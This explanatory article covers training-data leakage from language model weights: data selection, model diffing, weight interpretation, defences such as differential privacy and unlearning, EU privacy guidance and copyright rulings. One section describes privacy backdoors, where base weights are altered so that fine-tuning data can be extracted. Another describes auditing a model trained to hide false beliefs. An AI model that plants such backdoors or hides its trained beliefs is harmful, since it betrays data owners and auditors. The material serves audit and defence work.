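On the news task, SELECT closed nearly two-thirds of the accuracy gap between training on random texts and training on the real data. But even random texts gave 65.6% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, because the fine-tuned model had labeled them. Much of what the new model learned therefore came from those labels rather than from the choice of texts.

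SELECT also worked for ordinary text prediction. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, random texts gave a perplexity of 3.31, texts chosen by SELECT gave 2.30, and the real data gave 2.01. On the 1-billion-parameter version, however, choosing the most predictable texts, which doesn't require gradients, did about as well as SELECT (2.63 against 2.61).

The selected texts were not much closer to the originals than random texts were. Morris and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of texts by embedding every text and calculating how far one set of embeddings would have to move to match the other. On the news task, the distance to the originals was 1.11 for random texts and 1.07 for SELECT. It fell to 0.685 when they replaced all the selected texts with real ones. For text prediction, it barely changed, from 1.331 to 1.329. SELECT therefore finds a working substitute for the data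 rather than the data itself, even though the weights may have room to store a small fine-tuning dataset in full.

How well the substitute works depends on the public collection. In a comparison of sources for the news task, selecting from Wikipedia passages gave 79.2%, while selecting from short film reviews gave 36.3%. The auditor doesn't need to know which optimizer the developer used, since SELECT clearly outperformed random selection for every combination of three common optimizers.

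If the real data has leaked into the public collection, SELECT may be able to locate it. Accuracy rose and the distance fell as the leaked share grew from about 10% to 90%. But random selection would also pick up more real texts as their share grew, and these two measures don't show how many of those texts SELECT found. A rights-holder would need that count, checked against matched controls.

### Comparing how two models behave

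Instead of searching for matching texts, an auditor can run both models and study how their behaviour differs. Researchers have tested three such methods, mostly on models that they had fine-tuned on a known subject:

| Method | What it compares | Access needed to both models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens (October 2025) | Activations on unrelated text | Full weights | The broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models |
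| Contrastive Decoding Diffing (May 2026) | Token probabilities during generation | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Specific facts from 16 of 20 test models |
| Diff Mining (August 2026) | Token scores on ordinary web text | Scores for the whole vocabulary, and the same tokenizer | Words related to at least a third of 52 hidden biases |

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a method called the Activation Difference Lens. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations. They then found the tokens that this average most resembled. They also added a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning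 changed. When asked for a joke, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking responded with a "Cake Baking Method".

A GPT-5 agent was given these results and could also put five prompts to the two models. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the test models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but not the results. The agent with the results got most of the details right for only 30% of the models.

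The method can find words that aren't in the training data. One of the models was trained only on number sequences, designed in another experiment to give it a preference for cats, but the tokens the method found for it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, instead amplify the difference between the models as they generate text. They leave out the chat template and start from nothing, or from a single word such as "The" or "It". At each position, they give every token a score of

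$$(1+\beta)\log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\beta\log p_{\text{base}}$$

and sample from the resulting probabilities. They normally set $\beta$ to 1, which makes each token's chance proportional to $p_{\text{fine-tuned}}^2/p_{\text{base}}$. Suppose that both models give a common word a probability of 0.2, while fine-tuning has raised the name of a drug from 0.001 to 0.03. In normal sampling from the fine-tuned model, the common word is nearly seven times as likely as the drug. With the new scores, 0.2 for the word and 0.9 for the drug, the drug is 4.5 times as likely. To avoid promoting nonsense, they exclude any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability.

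They tested this on four models, each fine-tuned separately on five sets of false facts. A language model read 50 outputs from each fine-tuned model and described the training data. For 16 of the 20 fine-tuned models, the description included at least two specific facts, such as exact drug names or vote counts. Descriptions based on the Activation Difference Lens usually gave only the general subject. They call this "verbatim" recovery, but they graded the descriptions on names, numbers and procedures, not whole passages. The facts were unusually easy to recover because each dataset had many documents about the same few claims.

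The outputs also kept mentioning a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez. The model that wrote the training documents had invented her and reused her across unrelated subjects. In four of the five datasets, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents and in 14% to 48% of the outputs. An auditor could use such a name as evidence that a developer had trained on machine-written text. In the baking dataset, however, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the outputs, so her frequency in the outputs is a poor guide to her frequency in the data. A useful check would be to measure how often the same model mentions her after fine-tuning on human-written text.

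*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after fine-tuning without generating any text. It runs both versions on about 1,000 web texts and, at each of the first 30 positions in each text, lists the 100 tokens whose raw scores fine-tuning raised the most. It then finds the tokens that appear on the most lists. This can reveal words whose scores have risen but which the model would still almost never generate.

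Their hardest test was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI systems reward, and to hide them. The top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. One of the false beliefs was that recipes earn higher ratings if they include chocolate, and another concerned Kotlin code. These tokens indicate the subject of a belief but not the belief itself, and the researchers running the test already had the list of beliefs to match them against. An auditor without the list would have to follow up each token with questions. The choice of web text also matters, because they found a belief about colour words in Spanish only when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

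When a model has learned several subjects, a further step can group tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on both baking and computer code, one group was about baking and another was mostly about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents.

### Why narrow fine-tuning is easier to read

If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking words more likely everywhere, whatever the prompt. This constant shift then shows up on unrelated web text. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by computing the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations. They then replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the corresponding part from the base model. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data. It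 lowered the loss on ordinary text for two of the three models, as expected if the shift was a form of overfitting.

A model trained on varied data has no such shortcut. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject. Training a base model into a general-purpose chatbot left few traces or none. Diff Mining is more robust to dilution, and it outperformed the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data.

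Weight differences can still reveal something about the data used in broad fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, analysed the chat versions of an early OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They split the weight difference in each layer into separate directions, ranked these by how much each contributes to the change, and labelled the leading ones by the kind of text that activates them. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while the others had one or two. It also used emoji in half of the replies where they were suitable, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

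OLMo's public data made it possible to check some of these labels. In samples of 3,000 examples from two stages of fine-tuning, only three or four examples per sample, about 0.1%, concerned Midjourney. But political content, which made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the samples, had no direction, and mathematics, at 4.8% to 7.7%, accounted for only 1.5% of the directions. An auditor therefore can't estimate a subject's share of the data by counting directions, or conclude that a subject with no direction was absent from the data. Labelling random directions in the same way would show how often a plausible subject turns up by chance.

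### Getting a model to interpret weights

A model can also learn to describe changes in its own weights. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, training each to bring up a different topic only after a secret code. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, on 4,660 of these copies to make any copy with the adapter answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On 100 new copies of Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 without the adapter.

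The adapter works only for the kind of change it has learned to describe. It scored 1.25, barely above the minimum of 1, on copies fine-tuned on news stories instead of secret topics. An adapter trained on the news-story kind scored 4.22 on them but 1.22 on copies with secret topics. An auditor would therefore have to guess what kind of fine-tuning the developer did, and produce thousands of examples of it, before using this method. An adapter trained to report the secret codes got none of 100 right.

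Reconstructing a document from an adapter's weights is harder than naming its topic. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, propose sending a cloud service an adapter that represents a private document instead of the document. To test how private this is, they trained a model on nearly 30,000 examples, each a document with its adapter, and had it reconstruct 100 other documents from their adapters. It recovered at most 9% of the pairs of neighbouring words. Most outputs were repetitive or meaningless, and even in one of the best examples the names, dates and titles were wrong. A larger model wrote fluently but recovered no more of the key information.

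This result doesn't show that adapters are safe to publish. A separate network generated these adapters directly from the documents, and it had learned to produce adapters that support question answering rather than store exact wording. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the adapter to predict the text, and earlier experiments recovered phone numbers from models fine-tuned that way. The attack also treated the adapter only as a list of numbers. Someone who obtained the adapter could attach it to the base model and ask about the document, since the adapter is designed to let the model answer such questions.

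General-purpose models can also try to read weights without special training, but they may guess from what they already know. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools, every weight of small image classifiers as plain text and asked what the classifiers had been trained on. Claude did some of the arithmetic well and correctly inferred that one network was trained for only about three steps. It also recognized networks trained on CIFAR-10, a famous collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, but it answered CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food too.

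Two controls suggest that Claude's answer came only partly from what the network had learned. When Ahmed changed the order of the output categories, Claude still found which four belonged together, but it named them according to CIFAR-10's usual order, so every name was wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each layer's arrays, which destroyed what the network had learned, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, but with 45% confidence instead of 90%.

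These were mostly single runs on image networks with about 125,000 weights, so they don't establish what a model could infer about a language model. Ahmed also describes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra identified the language that a tiny language model was trained on and the game that another network had learned to play. The prompt for the game network said what each input represented. Such a reading is worth repeating with scrambled weights, because if the answer stays the same, it isn't evidence about the training data.

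### Base models that someone has altered

All of these comparisons assume that nobody has tampered with the base model. An adversary who supplies the base model can alter its weights so that, once fine-tuned, it reveals more about the fine-tuning data. If a hospital downloaded such a model, fine-tuned it on patients' notes and offered the result as a service, the model could reveal information about the notes even though the hospital never sent them to anyone.

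Feng and Tramèr's *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) shows that someone who alters a model's weights before fine-tuning could reconstruct individual fine-tuning examples. Another 2024 paper with the same main title describes alterations that make membership inference easier by giving chosen texts an abnormal loss. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) shows that the provider of an altered language model could later recover the private queries used to fine-tune it, with access only to the fine-tuned model's text output.

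An altered base model can also expose training data when the developer fine-tunes with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. Developers often choose a loose limit because attacks on ordinary models reveal much less than the limit would allow. Feng and Tramèr found that an altered base model lets an attacker come close to the limit, so a loose limit is unsafe unless the developer trusts the source of the weights. For the same reason, leakage measured on a model fine-tuned from unaltered weights can greatly understate the risk of fine-tuning from altered ones. An audit of a fine-tuned model should therefore record who supplied the base weights and whether the file matches the original developer's published version. A match rules out tampering by a third party, but not by the original developer.

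## Reducing leakage and deciding on release

Output filters and rate limits stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, so the only defences that last are those that changed the weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, draws the same distinction in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It says that measures that act on a model's outputs may make it harder to obtain personal data through queries, but not harder for someone with direct access to the model to extract it.

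| Defence | What it changes | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Output filters, rate limits, hidden probabilities | The service around the model | No effect |
| Trained refusals | How the model responds to requests | Users can skip the chat template or train the refusals away |
| Unlearning | The weights, after training | Further training can bring the text back |
| Removing duplicates, filtering personal data, fewer passes | What the model learns from, and how often | Lasts, with no guarantee |
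| Skipping tokens in the loss | Which tokens the model learns to predict | Lasts, mainly against verbatim copying |
| Differentially private training | How much one example can affect the weights | Lasts, with a provable limit |

Secure aggregation isn't in the table because it hides gradients during training and leaves the finished model unchanged.

### Changing the data and the loss

Repetition is the easiest cause of memorization to control. In Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, making one pass through the data instead of four almost eliminated exact recovery. Removing duplicates also helps. In 2021 Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorized passages about a tenth as often. But Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that a filter for exact copies misses near-copies. A model can also memorize an unusual text after training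 on it once.

For personal data, the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend that developers consider synthetic data and exclude websites that by their nature hold certain kinds of data before collecting anything. After collection, developers can filter by pattern and replace or disguise what remains. A pattern filter catches phone numbers and email addresses because they have a regular form, but it won't catch "the headteacher's husband is in rehab", which could identify someone in a small town.

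A developer can also change what the model learns from each text. Goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024, leaves some tokens out of the loss, for example one in four. The model still reads those tokens but never trains to predict them, so when it tries to reproduce the text it has to guess. Suppose that it has learned every other token of a 50-token suffix perfectly and gives each of the 12 skipped ones a probability of 0.5. The extraction probability is then

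$$0.5^{12}\approx 0.00024,$$

or about 1 in 4,000, instead of nearly 1.

The method must skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage, or the model would learn from one copy what it missed in another. It therefore chooses them by a fixed calculation on the few words before each token. If those words differ in one copy, the model may still learn the token from that copy. Training on the other three-quarters of the text also lowers the loss as usual, so a membership test may still work. An adversary with the weights could also try several words at a gap and see which one makes the next words easy to predict.

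Developers who use goldfish loss should therefore count near-verbatim copies as well as exact ones. Even ordinary models can produce many more near-verbatim copies than exact ones. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google reports about 24 times as much approximate memorization as exact memorization on average. It saw no personal information in the memorized outputs.

### What differential privacy guarantees

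Differential privacy limits how much any one example can change the chance of ending up with particular weights. Consider two versions of the dataset, identical except that one includes an example $x$. Training is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible weights,

$$P(\theta\in S\mid x\text{ included})\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\theta\in S\mid x\text{ left out})+\delta,$$

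and the same holds with the two versions swapped. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. $\delta$ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the $e^\varepsilon$ limit.

The bound on membership tests follows directly. Let $S$ be all the weights for which a test would flag $x$. The probability on the left is then the test's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

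$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon=2$ and a negligible $\delta$, a test with a 1% false-positive rate can detect at most $7.39\times 1\%\approx 7.4\%$ of members. A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by at most 7.4, so it can raise a 1% probability to at most about 7%.

This limit applies to every possible test, including future tests and those that use the full weights and all the other training data. Its false-positive rate is defined over repeated training runs without the disputed text, so it is the rate that Zhang and colleagues say an accuser needs.

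A differential privacy guarantee sets an upper limit on leakage and does not estimate actual leakage. An $\varepsilon$ of 2 allows a true-positive rate of up to 88% at a 12% false-positive rate, and an overall AUC of up to 0.88. The attacks on CheckMIABench did no better than guessing, even against models trained without any such guarantee. The guarantee protects the developer against better attacks and against leakage of unusual examples that an average would hide.

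The standard training method, DP-SGD, changes each step of ordinary training:

1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example, and shrink any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit.
3. Add up the gradients, then add random noise scaled to that limit.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

Clipping each example's gradient limits how much that example can influence the model, and the added noise hides whether the example was used. Larger batches help because the same noise is spread over more examples.

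### What counts as one example

The guarantee covers one "example", which the developer defines. Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter open-weight model from 2025, with $\varepsilon\le 2$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence can hold several short documents or part of a long one (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). *The Great Gatsby* would fill roughly 66 sequences, so these values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ do not apply to the book as a whole.

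Repeated documents are a further gap. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources stayed below three, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate example. If $k$ sequences contain the same text, the general rule multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $k$:

| Copies of the text | Combined $\varepsilon$ | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
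|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 54.6% |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% |

The last figure comes from applying the definition to the weights for which the test doesn't flag the text. A detailed analysis of the noise would probably give lower ceilings, but the published guarantee covers only single sequences.

The same applies to a fact that many different pages repeat. If fifty websites list someone's home address, removing any one page would barely change what the model learns, so the model can learn the address without violating the guarantee. A private model can learn that Paris is the capital of France for the same reason. A hospital that wants to protect patients rather than individual notes should treat all of a patient's notes as one example, which normally takes more noise or more patients for the same $\varepsilon$.

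The calculation of $\varepsilon$ already includes repeated passes through the data. VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, or about 53 trillion tokens in total. Its dataset had 13 trillion tokens, so training used each sequence about four times on average.

### The cost in capability

Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorization by prompting it with 50-token prefixes from about a million training samples and comparing its output with the next 50 tokens. They found no exact matches and none within a 10% edit distance, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorized a detectable amount. This is strong evidence against easy extraction, though they don't report extraction probabilities.

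The cost was large. These are scores for VaultGemma, the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size, and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy, AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
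| Factual accuracy, science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which scores the factual accuracy of text generated by the models. The largest relative loss is on trivia, as one would expect if private training mainly prevents a model from learning facts that few documents contain. But not all of the gap is due to private training, because VaultGemma also used the older Gemma 2 training recipe and shorter sequences.

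Sinha and colleagues called VaultGemma the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start, and the September 2026 comparison of factual accuracy still used it as the private model. VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters and roughly the ability of GPT-2, so it can't replace most current models. Developers can more easily use differential privacy for fine-tuning alone, where it protects a small, sensitive dataset. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling the resulting model "private" is misleading, because the base model may already have memorized personal data that private fine-tuning doesn't remove.

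### Whether unlearning lasts

Unlearning is an attempt to remove the effect of particular texts from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A simple version trains the model further to raise its loss on those texts while preserving its performance on other text. The model may then stop producing the texts, but that doesn't show that the information is gone.

In their 2024 paper *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger took models that had undergone unlearning and retrained them on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. They then tested the models on other supposedly unlearned facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on these other facts recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning, so most of the information had still been in the weights.

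An adversary may not need to retrain the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, also from 2024, examined unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful. The models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average at full precision, but 83% after the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, a common way to run models on cheaper hardware. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding mostly erased the changes.

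Newer unlearning methods may last longer. A developer who relies on one should round the weights, retrain the model on related text, and try to extract the removed text again. The best comparison is a model that never trained on the removed text, given the same treatment. If the unlearned model recovers the text faster than that model does, some of it remained. An unusually high loss on the removed text is also a warning sign, because an adversary could use it to identify which texts the developer tried to remove.

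Unlearning also doesn't affect copies of the weights that people already have. If the developer publishes a corrected version, an adversary can compare it with the old one and look for text whose probability fell sharply. The dependable way to protect text that must not leak is to remove it before training, or to retrain without it before publishing.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer has good reason to argue that its weights are anonymous. In December 2024, the EDPB rejected the idea that this is always true of models trained on personal data and asked regulators to decide case by case. Two things must both be so unlikely as to be insignificant, for every person whose data the developer used:

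- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain it through queries, whether or not they meant to

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology. The EDPB notes that regulators may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use, because nobody knows who will attack a public model or how.

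The test covers every person, so a low average extraction rate isn't enough to pass it. A single memorized medical record could make a model fail. The EDPB also treats a successful defence against known attacks as evidence only about those attacks. It asks regulators to check whether the developer used techniques such as differential privacy.

The EDPB gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and an extraction probability alone doesn't provide one. Suppose an adversary has the weights and knows all but the last four digits of a phone number. They can compute the probability of each of the 10,000 possible endings and rank them, so even a real ending with a probability of 1% might stand out. An audit should therefore test personal details against a realistic list of alternatives.

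In July 2026 the EDPB adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which cover anonymity in general. They explain that the same data can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another, depending on what each could do with it. They cite a case about an EU press release, in which the court had to consider what investigative journalists could find out, because journalists were among the release's intended readers. By the same reasoning, a developer who publishes weights for anyone to download should consider what skilled researchers could extract.

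The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The European Commission has also proposed writing this relative test into the GDPR, but the EU governments' version reportedly dropped the change. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* described the proposal's future as uncertain.

### Whether weights contain copies

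Copyright law asks a different question, and two courts answered it differently within a week in November 2025.

In Munich, the music-rights organization GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, questions as simple as "What are the lyrics to the song [title]?" could make ChatGPT produce long passages nearly identical to the lyrics. The court considered the passages too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and didn't require GEMA to identify where in the model the lyrics were.

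The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November that memorizing the lyrics in the model's weights was itself a reproduction under copyright law. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, it made no difference that the model stored the lyrics as probabilities. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) adds that the text and data mining exception covered copying to prepare the training data, but not the training itself.

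OpenAI has appealed. It argues that models learn statistical patterns and don't store copies that anyone can simply retrieve, as Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April. Google accepts in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* that its models memorize text, but similarly denies implying that they "contain" it.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any training had happened in the UK, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains. It still claimed that Stability had brought an "infringing copy", the model, into the country. The High Court rejected this claim on 4 November. According to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*, the judge held that an infringing copy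 must at some point have consisted of, contained or stored the work, and that the model never had.

The two courts reached different results in different kinds of cases. The Munich court started from lyrics that users could extract from the model, while the London court interpreted a rule about imported copies in a case about images. It isn't clear how an English court would rule on a language model that can reproduce nearly all of a novel.

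On 31 July 2026 the Munich court went further in GEMA's case against Suno, a music generator. It held that a stored work is a copy if a simple, open-ended prompt can retrieve all of it, according to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*. The court also compared the model to compressed formats such as JPEG and MP3, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Suno plans to appeal. The OpenAI case was still pending at Munich's higher court in September. Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced a Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026.

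The EU's top court may not resolve the question soon. Its first case on generative AI concerns a Hungarian publisher's claim that Google's Gemini used its articles. On 3 November 2026 the court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, recommended not answering the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained on those articles. He did suggest that EU law generally permits training on protected works. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) lists the conditions, which include lawful access and no valid opt-out by the owner. Landauro and Foo (2026) report in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* that Szpunar's opinion isn't binding and that the court will rule in the coming months.

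The Munich rulings make the method of extraction important to auditors. A request for a song by its title is clearly a simple prompt. The search that recovered *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, which took nine attempts to set up, is much harder to describe that way. An auditor's report for a court should therefore identify which results came from simple prompts.

### A release checklist

Some of the evidence is available only if the developer plans for it. Before training, the developer should set aside a random sample of the data as controls and insert random marker texts, repeating some more often than others. It should also record the sources, filters and number of passes for each training stage, and who supplied any base weights.

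Each row below adds to the ones above it, except the last, which applies during training.

| What outsiders will have | Evidence needed | Reason not to release |
|---|---|---|
| Text output | Copying rates for ordinary prompts over repeated attempts, with outputs searched against the whole dataset | Ordinary prompts produce private details or long protected passages |
| Token probabilities | True-positive rates at 1% and 0.1% false positives; extraction probabilities for the worst documents as well as the average | A sensitive record is detectable, or stands out among realistic alternatives |
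| Full weights | The same tests on raw text without the chat template, after rounding the weights, and after further training, with controls given the same treatment | Text that refusals or unlearning had hidden comes back |
| Weights and the base model or earlier checkpoints | Token-by-token membership tests against the base model; an attempt to identify the fine-tuning data by comparing the two | The comparison exposes members or confidential facts |
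| Gradients shared during training | The number of tokens in each update against the model's hidden dimension or adapter size; recovery attacks adapted to the defences in use | Participants or the server can recover private text |

A developer who claims differential privacy should state $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, what counts as one example, how often text repeats across examples, and which stages of training the guarantee covers.

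A published fine-tuned model belongs in the fourth row if its base model is already public, even if the developer releases only one file. If a model passes the first two rows but fails the third, the developer can still offer it as a hosted service, where filters and rate limits work, while retraining it without the leaked text.
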